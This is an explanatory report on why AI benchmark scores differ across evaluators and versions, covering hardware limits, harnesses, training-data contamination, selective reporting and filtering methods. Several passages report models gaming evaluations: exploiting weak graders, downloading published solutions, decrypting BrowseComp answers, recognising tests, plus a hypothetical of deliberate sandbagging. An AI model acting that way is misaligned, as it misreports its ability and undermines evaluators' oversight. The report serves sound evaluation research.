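Coding agents run programs as they work, so their scores depend on the computer as well as the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processor limits, with the same harness and tasks each time. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the resources the benchmark recommends, and the loosest had no cap.

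The model scored 6 points higher with no cap on resources than under the strictest limit. Increasing resources up to three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score barely moved because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, failures fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 because the model could now succeed with methods that need a lot of memory.

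Changing a test's memory limit can favour one version over another, because models approach the same task differently. On one statistical task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others implement the mathematics themselves and need very little memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. Even at their fastest, SWE-bench Verified scores rise only slightly more than 3 points in a month.

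### Harnesses

Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching harnesses changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness (2026)*, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

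Most such comparisons rest on a single run of each pairing of model and harness, so some of the gap may be luck. Liu and Han (2026) checked this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in three harnesses and then repeating runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%.

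No harness was best overall. With one Qwen model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two on a larger set of 445 tasks, probably in part because it did not continue replies that hit the length limit. But with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of the others.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks and found that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. But the models varied widely, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and the harnesses still differed by about 9 points, which is more than the difference between most versions released a month apart.

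How much the harness changes scores also depends on the kind of work. On *InfoOrgBench (2026)*, which tests how well agents organise scattered information, no harness moved the average score by more than 0.7 points. On *OfficePrism (2026)*, a test of business tasks, the gap between a model's highest and lowest scores across five harnesses ranged from 3.5 to 15.4 points, depending on the model.

### Why developers and outsiders report different scores

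Developers' scores and independent scores mostly agree on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results for eight models with published figures, nearly all from the developers, and found no significant differences. But its standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so it could have missed a developer's score that was a point or two too high.

Agentic tests leave more room for choice, and which harness is reasonable depends on what the tester wants to measure. A developer often uses its own harness, which shows what the model can do with good tools. An outsider who wants to rank many models may run them all in one plain harness, as CAIS does for SWE-bench Pro.

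Smaller choices add to the gap:

- OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because the others did not work on its systems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484.
- OpenAI reports gains of up to 3 points on the same test from using its newer programming interface.
- Some companies that host open models cut replies short or return errors, and an evaluator may count these as wrong answers.
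- Two evaluators may use different editions of a test. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and correcting them raised scores by up to 12 points.

### Rules for a fair comparison

The safest way to compare two versions is to run both afresh, instead of setting a new result beside an old published one. An evaluator should:

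- Use the same questions, answer key and grading software. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show what a change requires: a new first number means running the models again, a new second number means regrading old answers, and a new third number means the old scores stand.
- Use the same harness release, prompts, tools and internet access. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71% of attempts.
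- Set the same limits on memory, time and tokens, high enough that neither version often reaches them. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours per task, and the strongest models rarely run out of time.
- Match the effort setting, or the cost per task if price matters more.
- Run both versions equally often and alternate them, so that slow servers affect both. Anthropic's researchers noticed scores varying with the time of day, though they did not measure the effect.
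- Choose the number of runs in advance, and publish the result for every question. Outsiders who have only the two totals can't make a paired comparison.

### When a fixed harness suits the older version

A fixed harness can still be unfair to the new version. Engineers write prompts and set limits for the models they have, and a later model may work differently. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes hit the time and output limits. The maintainers had not switched on a longer output setting that might have helped.

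A fixed token budget can also make progress look slower than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Newer models gain more from a larger budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. AISI measured progress on cybersecurity tasks by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Time horizons have wide error intervals, but they doubled much faster with a larger budget, every 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens compared with every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million.

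An old harness does not always lower a model's score, though. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, and its score on the 45 hard tasks was within one task of its usual result. But 45 tasks are too few to rule out a loss of several points.

The alternative is to give each version the harness that suits it best. *Harness-Bench (2026)* tested ten models in seven harnesses, choosing a harness for each model on one set of tasks and scoring it on another. In all 20 repetitions, this beat using a single harness for all models. Choosing on separate tasks is essential because, as Epoch AI warns, customising a harness for each model can turn into tuning it to the test. Both versions should also get the same amount of tuning.

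*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors run a company's own set-up and a standard one, and report both results. To compare two versions, an evaluator can run each of them in the old harness and the new one. Suppose the scores are:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 | 62 |
| New version | 61 | 68 |

A customer who keeps the old harness gains one point from the new version, and a customer who replaces both the model and the harness gains eight. The new version leads the old one by six points in the new harness but only one in the old harness, which suggests that the old harness was limiting its score. But the five-point difference between those leads combines the errors of four scores. With 500 tasks and independent errors, its standard error is about 4.3 points, so a single run of each pairing is not enough to establish that the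 harness had this effect.

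## Why a score can rise without a matching rise in ability

A gain can be many times its standard error without showing that the new version is more capable. An advantage that both versions share mostly cancels out when an evaluator subtracts one score from the other. So a false gain requires a change between versions, such as the new one having seen more of the answers or practised that kind of question more.

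### Answers in the training data

Developers train models on text and code from the public web, and many benchmarks draw on the same material. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source Python projects, and anyone can read the original fixes. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that even a single copy of a test set in the training data lowered small models' loss (their prediction error) below the minimum expected without contamination. The largest of these models had only 344 million parameters, so the effect on a frontier model could differ.

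In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised coding projects to measure how much familiarity with them adds to models' scores. They reworded the issues, consistently renamed files, classes and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Every model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Fall |
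|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, but it was tested on 300 tasks that the researchers chose because they had the strongest evidence of leakage. Renaming things caused most of the fall, while rewording the issues made almost no difference on its own. The models seem to have relied more on knowing the project than on recognising the question.

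The disguise might also make code harder to read, even for a model that has never seen the code. Chen and colleagues checked this on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 19 (17.27%) with or without the disguise. But a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. Some of the lost points also reflect a real ability, because a customer who works on Django, one of the 12 projects, benefits from a model that knows Django well.

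Anthropic has argued that memorisation explains little of its own models' progress. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic removed every problem that any of the compared models showed signs of having memorised (8 to 15% of each of three SWE-bench tests), the new model's lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. This is good evidence that copied solutions are not the main cause of the lead, but weaker evidence against vaguer memories, because a model that has memorised a bug's location can still write its own fix and pass the filter.

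Contamination can be much larger than the gain between two versions. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7%. Without any tools or extended reasoning, Mythos Preview still answered 24.0% correctly. Some of its longer answers showed real deduction, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% it got right in short answers a better upper limit on memorisation. That limit is nearly five times the 3.2-point gain. The gain may still be real, because Opus 4.6 may have remembered some answers too, and both models could have found many of them by searching.

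### Answers found during the test

A model can also look up an answer while taking the test, as DeepSeek and Qwen models did in most of Liu and Han's early runs. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A newer model that searches better will find more of these answers, so its score will rise even if its coding has not improved.

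Evaluators can fairly easily stop models from looking up answers on coding tests. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes all project history dated after the issue. On tests where searching is part of the task, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the questions and marks looked-up answers as wrong. Neither approach helps if the question contains the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues in which about a third of successful SWE-bench repairs had the solution in the issue text or its comments.

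### Practice on the same kind of question

A developer can keep every test question out of training and still prepare a model for the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) called this "training on the test task", meaning any use of knowledge about a test to decide what to train on. They don't regard it as cheating, and it may teach the model something useful, but it makes comparisons misleading when one model has had more of it than another. To correct for this, they gave every model the same extra training on similar questions before testing it, and much of the newer models' advantage over older ones disappeared. Outsiders can rarely do this with closed frontier models, because it requires training them further.

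Evaluators can check whether a gain carries over to a different test of the same ability. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that a model must work out without instructions. The previous record was 7.8%, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5%. But Kaliaperumal reports that on Witness, a separate puzzle test, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. He considers this consistent with training on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. It could also mean that the two tests require different skills. A Witness score for Opus 4.8 would be more useful than the comparison with rivals, because it would show whether Opus 5 had improved on that test.

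*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of open models to estimate the best score developers could expect from a given amount of pretraining computation, and checked whether that limit moved between mid-2022 and early 2025. The limit stayed nearly constant on four of six benchmarks. If developers had steadily trained their models more for every test, and this had raised scores, all six limits should have risen. The limit did keep rising on difficult mathematics problems, but the data can't distinguish better training methods from more training on that kind of problem. For frontier models, the study found no clear sign that contamination had inflated scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

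### Keeping the luckiest variant

Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that a few developers tested several private variants there and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good and that their scores differ only by chance, following a bell curve with a standard error of 1. Let Φ(*z*) be the share of the curve below *z*. The probability that all 27 scores fall below *z* is Φ(*z*)²⁷, which equals one half when

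Φ(*z*) = 0.5^(1/27) ≈ 0.975

This gives a *z* of 1.95, so half the time the best variant's score is more than 1.95 standard errors above the true value. On average it is 2.0 standard errors above, a gain the developer gets without improving any model.

If a developer reports the best of 27 equally good variants for both the last version and this one, the upward biases in the two scores roughly cancel. But the best of three is only about 0.85 standard errors too high on average, compared with about 2 for the best of 27. A developer who tested three variants of the last version and 27 of this one would therefore gain about 1.15 standard errors from selection alone.

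The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that a claimed boost of more than 100 rating points came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The operators estimate that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning 51.6% of comparisons against an equal model. They add that any developer may test several variants, and that the bias fades as new users vote. They also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, they would label the resulting rating provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

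LMArena has the stronger argument about the size of the bias, and developers who choose among variants will often pick one that really is better. But 2,000 new votes don't remove all of the bias if the old votes still count. Adding them to the 3,000 votes used to pick the winner would leave three-fifths of the bias, or nearly 7 of the 11 points. A fixed benchmark has no new voters, so an evaluator would need new questions to remove the bias.

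### Passing the grader without doing the task

Grading software usually checks only part of what a task asks for. A model can pass by doing just that part. Reinforcement learning may encourage this because it adjusts the model towards whatever scores well.

A model can pass a coding task without fully solving it if the tests are too weak. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives a rough idea of how common such tests are in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious, and both AI agents and software engineers then examined those. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, had tests that would let an incomplete solution pass. The agents' figure was 4.1%, or about 30 tasks. These figures don't show how many models passed with incomplete solutions, and a capable model may solve the whole task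 anyway.

Coding problems with no legitimate solution make it easier to measure how often models exploit a grader, because every pass is a cheat. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 45.0% for Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Mythos Preview. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates fell to 37.5% and 20.0%. Mythos Preview, the newer model, exploited graders less, so weak tests would make its progress over Opus 4.6 look smaller than it was.

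Test writers can respond by adding checks, but stricter tests also reject correct solutions more often. When OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified, it found that rejecting correct solutions was the more common fault.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 23 February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

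OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

- In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that the task description did not specify. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the task. One description covers a single bug, but its tests cover three.
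- The other 5.1% had various problems.

The first evidence of memorisation came from OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

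OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task, over 15 turns each, to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced specific details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the fix and details of the task description. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have given hints, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

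OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so its experiment shows that contamination existed but not how many points it added to scores. Chen and colleagues tried to count cases of contamination by having human experts reveal each issue to a model piece by piece and look for details it had not yet been shown. For every model they tested, more than 65% of tasks showed some leakage, and on more than 18% the model recalled part of the repair or its tests. The lower figure is more reliable, because a model can sometimes guess which file is at fault from the issue alone.

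### What a score of 97% shows

The audit found about 82 faulty tasks (59.4% of 138), or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest score possible with honest solutions would be 83.6%. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one commenter had expected scores to level off well below 100% and was not sure that 93.9% was possible.

Scores then rose to as high as 97.0%, for Claude Opus 5 on Vals AI's list. Anthropic reports an average of 96.0% for the same model over five runs. A score of 97.0% leaves 15 failures, so on the same tasks Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. One possible explanation is that it already knew the answers.

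The count of 82 faulty tasks is sound, and if anything low. OpenAI audited only the 138 tasks that o3 found difficult, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362, but some of those may be faulty as well. A faulty task can still be solvable. A strict test rejects many correct solutions but not necessarily all of them, and o3 could have solved some of the 138 tasks in a few of its 64 runs. Similarly, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, yet the best score is 80.3%, which suggests that models can pass some of the broken tasks.

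So there are innocent ways to reach 97%, some more convincing than others:

- Newer models may be better at guessing unstated requirements from the surrounding code. This is a useful skill in real projects, and probably the best of the innocent explanations.
- There may be fewer faulty tasks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%. But if those tasks were impossible, the highest score would still be 90 to 95%.
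- The benchmark's maintainers have repaired many tasks over time. However, the repairs that Epoch AI describes were to tasks that did not run reliably, and would not help with a test that demands an unstated name.
- Harnesses have improved. When Epoch AI upgraded its own in February 2026, scores rose significantly. A better harness can't reveal a missing function name, though, unless it leaves the project's later history in place. Vals AI runs the tasks in isolated sandboxes but does not say whether it removes that history.

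A score of 97% may therefore reflect some memorisation, which makes the recent gains hard to interpret. On Vals AI's list, Opus 5 solved 103 more tasks than Claude Opus 4.5. The 82 faulty tasks could account for anywhere from none of that gain to 80% of it.

Newer tests suggest that much of the progress is real. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 68.8% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination. Opus 4.8 scored 59.0%, so the gain was 9.8 points, compared with 8.4 on SWE-bench Verified. The gap between developers' models varied more across benchmarks, with Opus 5 leading OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 14.6 points on SWE-bench Pro but trailing it by 3.9 on DeepSWE. Contamination, faulty tests or the kinds of task involved could explain part of that difference.

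OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified but withdrew that advice less than five months later, on 8 July, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

### When a score is too low

Scores can also understate ability, which distorts a comparison just as much if it affects one version more than the other. Safety systems can cause this. When Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5 on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult technical tasks, the model's safety classifiers intervened in 26% of attempts and passed requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 33.7%, while Opus 5, whose classifiers intervened in only 4% of attempts, scored 44.4%. If Fable 5's interrupted attempts did no better than Opus 4.8's average of 18.7%, it scored about 39% on the rest, so nearly half of the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 may come from the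 safeguards. The lower score is still the right one for customers who have to use Fable 5 with its safeguards on.

A score can also understate a model's ability because of how the model was prompted. On FrontierCode, a test of whether a project could accept a model's code as written, Opus 5 did worse at the highest effort settings than at medium effort because it made improvements nobody had asked for, which the grader penalised. A brief instruction to stay within the task restored its performance on most of the affected tasks, but Anthropic reported the score without that instruction.

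Time limits lower some models' scores. Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 92.1% after Anthropic used corrected tasks and raised the limit to four hours. The same changes raised GPT-5.4's score from 68.3% to 75.3%, so the gap between the two models widened by about three points.

If the old model's score is too low, the new model's gain can look larger than it is. On Toolathlon, a test of 108 office and web tasks, the public leaderboard gives Opus 4.8 a score of 76.2%. The leaderboard counts 11 of the model's 324 attempts as failures because the harness produced no output. In Anthropic's harness, Opus 4.8 scored 79.9% and Opus 5 scored 80.6%, a gain of 0.7 points. Comparing Opus 5's result with the published score for Opus 4.8 would show a gain of 4.4 points.

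A model may also change its behaviour because it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 did this mildly on the `edit_only` task, where it wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior" and implemented the parameter. That helped its score, but recognising a test could also lower a model's score. A model that had learned that strong results lead to restrictions might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating the test would not expose this, because the model could hold back every time. If two versions were equally able but only the newer one recognised the test and held back, the newer one would appear less able.

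## How evaluation sets are kept out of training data

A developer can't easily make a trained model forget an answer, so most protection against contamination has to come before training, starting with the choice of questions.

### Questions a model has not seen

Evaluators can pay experts to write new questions and keep them unpublished, as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath. This works only if the experts invent the questions themselves. A mathematician short of time may instead adapt a problem from an old exam, and the original may be online with its solution.

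A cheaper method is to test a model on material that appeared after its training cut-off, the date at which the developer stopped collecting data. LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, records the publication date of every programming-contest problem it uses. One DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023 than on earlier ones, which suggests that it had trained on the earlier ones.

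Dated questions are less useful for comparing versions released a month apart, because the questions must be newer than both models' training cut-offs. If a contest site publishes 30 suitable problems a month, and the newer model's data ends two months before the test, only 60 problems qualify. At a score of 50%, the standard error on 60 problems is about 6.5 percentage points.

A new exam can also include questions similar to ones already online. In February 2025 the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos searched the web for questions from that month's AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. He found close matches for several, including one about number bases.

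Companies can avoid both problems by testing on material they have never published, such as their own code.

### OpenAI's codebase sample

OpenAI keeps a sample of its internal code out of training data for evaluation. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes the sample as a fixed dataset on which OpenAI has measured 13 models since GPT-3.5. The test measures how well each model predicts the next token of the code.

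*GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on Glenn Lockwood's website, transcribes parts of an April 2025 recording in which OpenAI staff discussed training GPT-4.5. One speaker said that tests designed for people lose much of their meaning when a model can train on the entire internet, so the field mainly looks at how well a model compresses held-out data. The speaker warned that if the held-out data is too similar to the training data, a change that merely helps the model memorise will seem to make it smarter.

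OpenAI staff said their internal codebase was "still the best thing" they had found for evaluation, because they knew it was "not out there". The discussion included a joke that a model is its "monorepo loss", its prediction error on the single repository that holds the company's code. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* adds that OpenAI deliberately excludes such datasets from training and maintains them carefully, but this is the article's summary, not a quotation from staff.

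Web crawlers can't reach code behind a company's login, but parts of a private codebase may still have public copies. Programmers paste in code from open-source libraries, and OpenAI has released some of its own software, including the programming language Triton. A careful developer would therefore remove any file from the sample that closely matches public code.

When an evaluation set is sampled from a company's internal code, the company's own data is a bigger contamination risk than the web. Engineers at AI companies use their models to work on internal code, so records of those sessions contain parts of it. If the company trains on these records, the sample can leak into the training data without becoming public. Only the company's internal rules prevent this.

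If the sample includes AI-written code, newer models' loss could fall partly because they have trained on similar output. People wrote almost all code from before GPT-3.5, while AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories. OpenAI could check for this effect by scoring the files written before GPT-3.5 separately.

The sample is also small, which OpenAI admits, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's published curve is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. All 13 models were tested on the same code, so its difficulty is the same for each. But a small sample may come from a few projects, and a model that improves mainly at that kind of code will seem to have improved more broadly than it has.

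OpenAI has tested its models on internal code since GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic has a similar test on its own codebase, and Kaplan points out that the two companies' figures therefore can't be compared directly. Each company keeps its code secret to protect the test, so no one can run both companies' models on the same code.

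### Access limits, encryption and canary strings

The simplest safeguard inside a company is to restrict which people and programs can open the test files. Restricting the programs that gather training data matters more than limiting staff access, because a program that can read every folder will collect a test set along with everything else.

Benchmark authors can encrypt their test data before publishing it, as *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi et al., 2023) recommends. Crawlers then collect only scrambled text, even if the key is on the same page. This prevents accidental training on the questions, but anyone who wants to read them still can. BrowseComp, a web-research test, is encrypted this way, and Anthropic has described a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, found the decryption method and decrypted the answers.

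A canary string is a long random marker that authors put in every file of a test set. Developers can search their training data for the string and drop any document that contains it. The search takes little effort and has almost no false alarms, because nobody would type the same string by chance. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, made the practice popular.

Canary strings don't help when someone copies a question into a forum post without the string, or when a developer doesn't filter for it. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its GPT-4 results because parts of the benchmark had accidentally entered the training data, according to the model's 2023 technical report.

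Canary strings can also serve as a test of a finished model. If a model can complete a string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on documents that contain it. But those documents may be web pages about canary strings, and a model that fails the test may have been trained on copies of the questions that lacked the string.

### What a matching filter misses

Developers also search the training data for the test questions themselves. A common method is to look for any sequence of *n* consecutive words that appears in both a test question and a training document. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, uses sequences of eight words.

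The AIME question about number bases shows how easily this can fail. In slightly simplified form, it reads:

*Find the sum of all integer bases greater than 9 in which 17 is a divisor of 97.*

In base *b*, 17 means *b* + 7 and 97 means 9*b* + 7, which equals 9(*b* + 7) − 56. So *b* + 7 must divide 56. The bases above 9 that work are 21 and 49, and the answer is 70.

The question has 18 words and therefore 11 eight-word sequences. Suppose a web page has the same question with "larger" instead of "greater" and "factor" instead of "divisor". The first eight sequences all contain "greater" and the last three all contain "divisor", so none of the 11 appears on the page, and the filter does not remove the question or its answer. With 13-word sequences, changing "greater" alone would be enough to avoid a match.

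A full paraphrase is even harder to catch. The problem could be reworded as "For which number bases above nine does the numeral 17 divide 97 exactly? Add them together," which shares no two consecutive words with the original.

Matching shorter sequences would catch more copies of test questions but also flag far more unrelated text, since thousands of different problems begin with "find the sum of all". *K2-Horizon* reports that its filter won't find paraphrased or translated questions.

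Filters can also fail because of ordinary software errors. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, says an error in preparing the data stopped the first version of its filter from working on SQuAD v2, a reading test. The filter also mishandled DROP, whose short questions about long passages did not suit the method. The team concentrated its filtering on the later part of pretraining because earlier studies had found that models memorise most strongly near the end.

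### Why a low contamination rate can mislead

Developers often report contamination as a share of their training data, and the figures look very small. *K2-Horizon* scanned its data against 208 benchmarks and removed matches for the 18 on which it reports results. The worst-affected dataset had matches in 0.026% of its documents.

The share of the test that leaked matters more to anyone reading a score. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) searched for matching 13-word sequences and flagged 161 of 36,934 test items, or 0.4%. Removing them barely changed the study's comparison. This suggests that verbatim copies had little effect, but a 13-word search misses most reworded copies.

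A more thorough search finds more contamination. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, compares each training sample with every question in 30 benchmarks. Two measures of similarity produce a shortlist, and a language model then classifies each candidate as a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or method, or merely similar in style. The team tested the process by planting contaminated samples.

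The filter removed 20,671 samples, only about 0.09% of the data used after pretraining. But those samples matched 1,808 test questions (6.0% of the total) in 22 of the 30 benchmarks.

Suppose a model would normally get half of those questions right, and training on the leaked samples lets it answer all of them correctly. Its average score would rise by 3 points (half of 6%), nearly as much as a month of progress on SWE-bench Verified at its fastest pace. The actual effect could be much smaller, since a model doesn't memorise everything it sees only once.

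In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions, which raised its scores on those tests to GPT-4's level. String matching did not detect the reworded questions.

### What the largest developers say they filter

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) describes three filters. One removes documents with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. Another removes documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences also appear in a test. The third looks for canary strings. Reworded AIME questions and answers still got through, and the model sometimes gave the right answer after reasoning that did not lead to it.

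For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also filtered images by comparing compact fingerprints, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of that model's system card. The fingerprints can match slightly altered copies of a picture, such as resized ones. Some leakage is still inevitable, according to the summary, so Anthropic chooses a different check for each benchmark.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes a simpler check, in which the company searched the training data for three random 50-character extracts from each test question, ignoring spaces and symbols. This method can flag a harmless document that happens to quote the same sentence, and it misses paraphrases.

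Google's first Gemini report (2023) says the company searched for test data and removed it, and describes an experiment on how a leak could affect scores. Google trained Gemini Ultra for about a hundred extra steps on web pages related to the practice questions, rather than the test questions, for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The model then scored 96.0%, compared with 87.8% in the main results, though the two tests used different numbers of worked examples in the prompt.

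### When training tasks and test tasks are related

Text filters can't detect training on tasks that merely resemble a test. In reinforcement learning, the training tasks can have the same source, template or grader as a test without sharing any of its questions.

| What training and test share | Example | What to keep separate |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Different bugs from the same software project | Whole projects |
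| Template | The same word problem with new numbers | Whole templates |
| Grader | A model that judges both and prefers long answers | Graders |

Dividing tasks at random between training and test data, the usual method, does not work when many tasks come from the same template. Suppose a developer has 100 templates for maths problems, generates 50 problems from each, and sets aside a random fifth of the problems for testing. A template is new to the model only if all 50 of its problems land in that fifth. The chance of this is 0.2⁵⁰, so the model will have practised on every template. Setting aside 20 whole templates instead gives a test of the same size that measures whether the model can solve problems from new templates.

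Coding tasks for training and evaluation can also be kept separate by project. SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks for coding agents, draws on 11 projects that do not appear in SWE-bench. A developer that wants to keep training on a popular project can instead split that project's tasks by date, but the model will still have learned more about that project than about a new one.

Evaluators can easily overlook the judge that grades the answers. If a model learns during training that a particular judge rewards long answers with many headings, it will also score well on a test that uses the same judge. Evaluators should use a different judge for the test and, because that judge may share the preference, have people grade some of the answers too.

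In the Nemotron data, 5,878 of the removed samples (28%) came from reinforcement learning. A filter that compares individual samples with individual questions finds that kind of overlap, but it can't tell when two different tasks came from the same project. Developers therefore need to record the origin of every task and split the data before training.

How strictly to separate training and evaluation data depends on the claim. Randomly splitting one company's spreadsheets is enough to show that a model has become better at that company's spreadsheets, but showing that it has become better at office work requires testing it on spreadsheets from companies that are absent from the training data.

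### Leaks while the test is in use

An outside evaluator testing a closed model usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu et al., 2024) reviewed 255 papers that had tested OpenAI's models. In about 42% of them, researchers had sent test data in a way that let OpenAI train on it, around 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in total.

Evaluators can now choose services whose terms prohibit training on customer data, and some negotiate agreements that the developer will keep no copy of their data. Scale AI, which runs leaderboards with private questions, lists a model only if its developer is encountering the questions for the first time. This rule makes month-to-month comparison difficult because the developer's next version will not qualify on the same questions.

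A transcript of an agent's work on a coding task can leak more than the question alone, because it includes the task and often a correct solution. Submitters to the SWE-bench leaderboard publish such transcripts so that others can check them, but crawlers can read them too. Inside a company, transcripts may end up in logs from which another team later selects training data. Labelling each test run when it starts is much easier than finding all the transcripts afterwards.

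Test problems can also leak into training data through the people who write them. Developers buy training tasks from specialist companies, which hire doctors, programmers and mathematicians to write them, and test-makers recruit from the same groups. A physicist who has written a good test problem may unintentionally leak it by writing a variation for a training contract a month later. Scale AI both sells training data and runs tests, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. Contracts can forbid writers to reuse their work, but neither the developer nor the test-maker can check for reuse without comparing the training tasks with the test problems.

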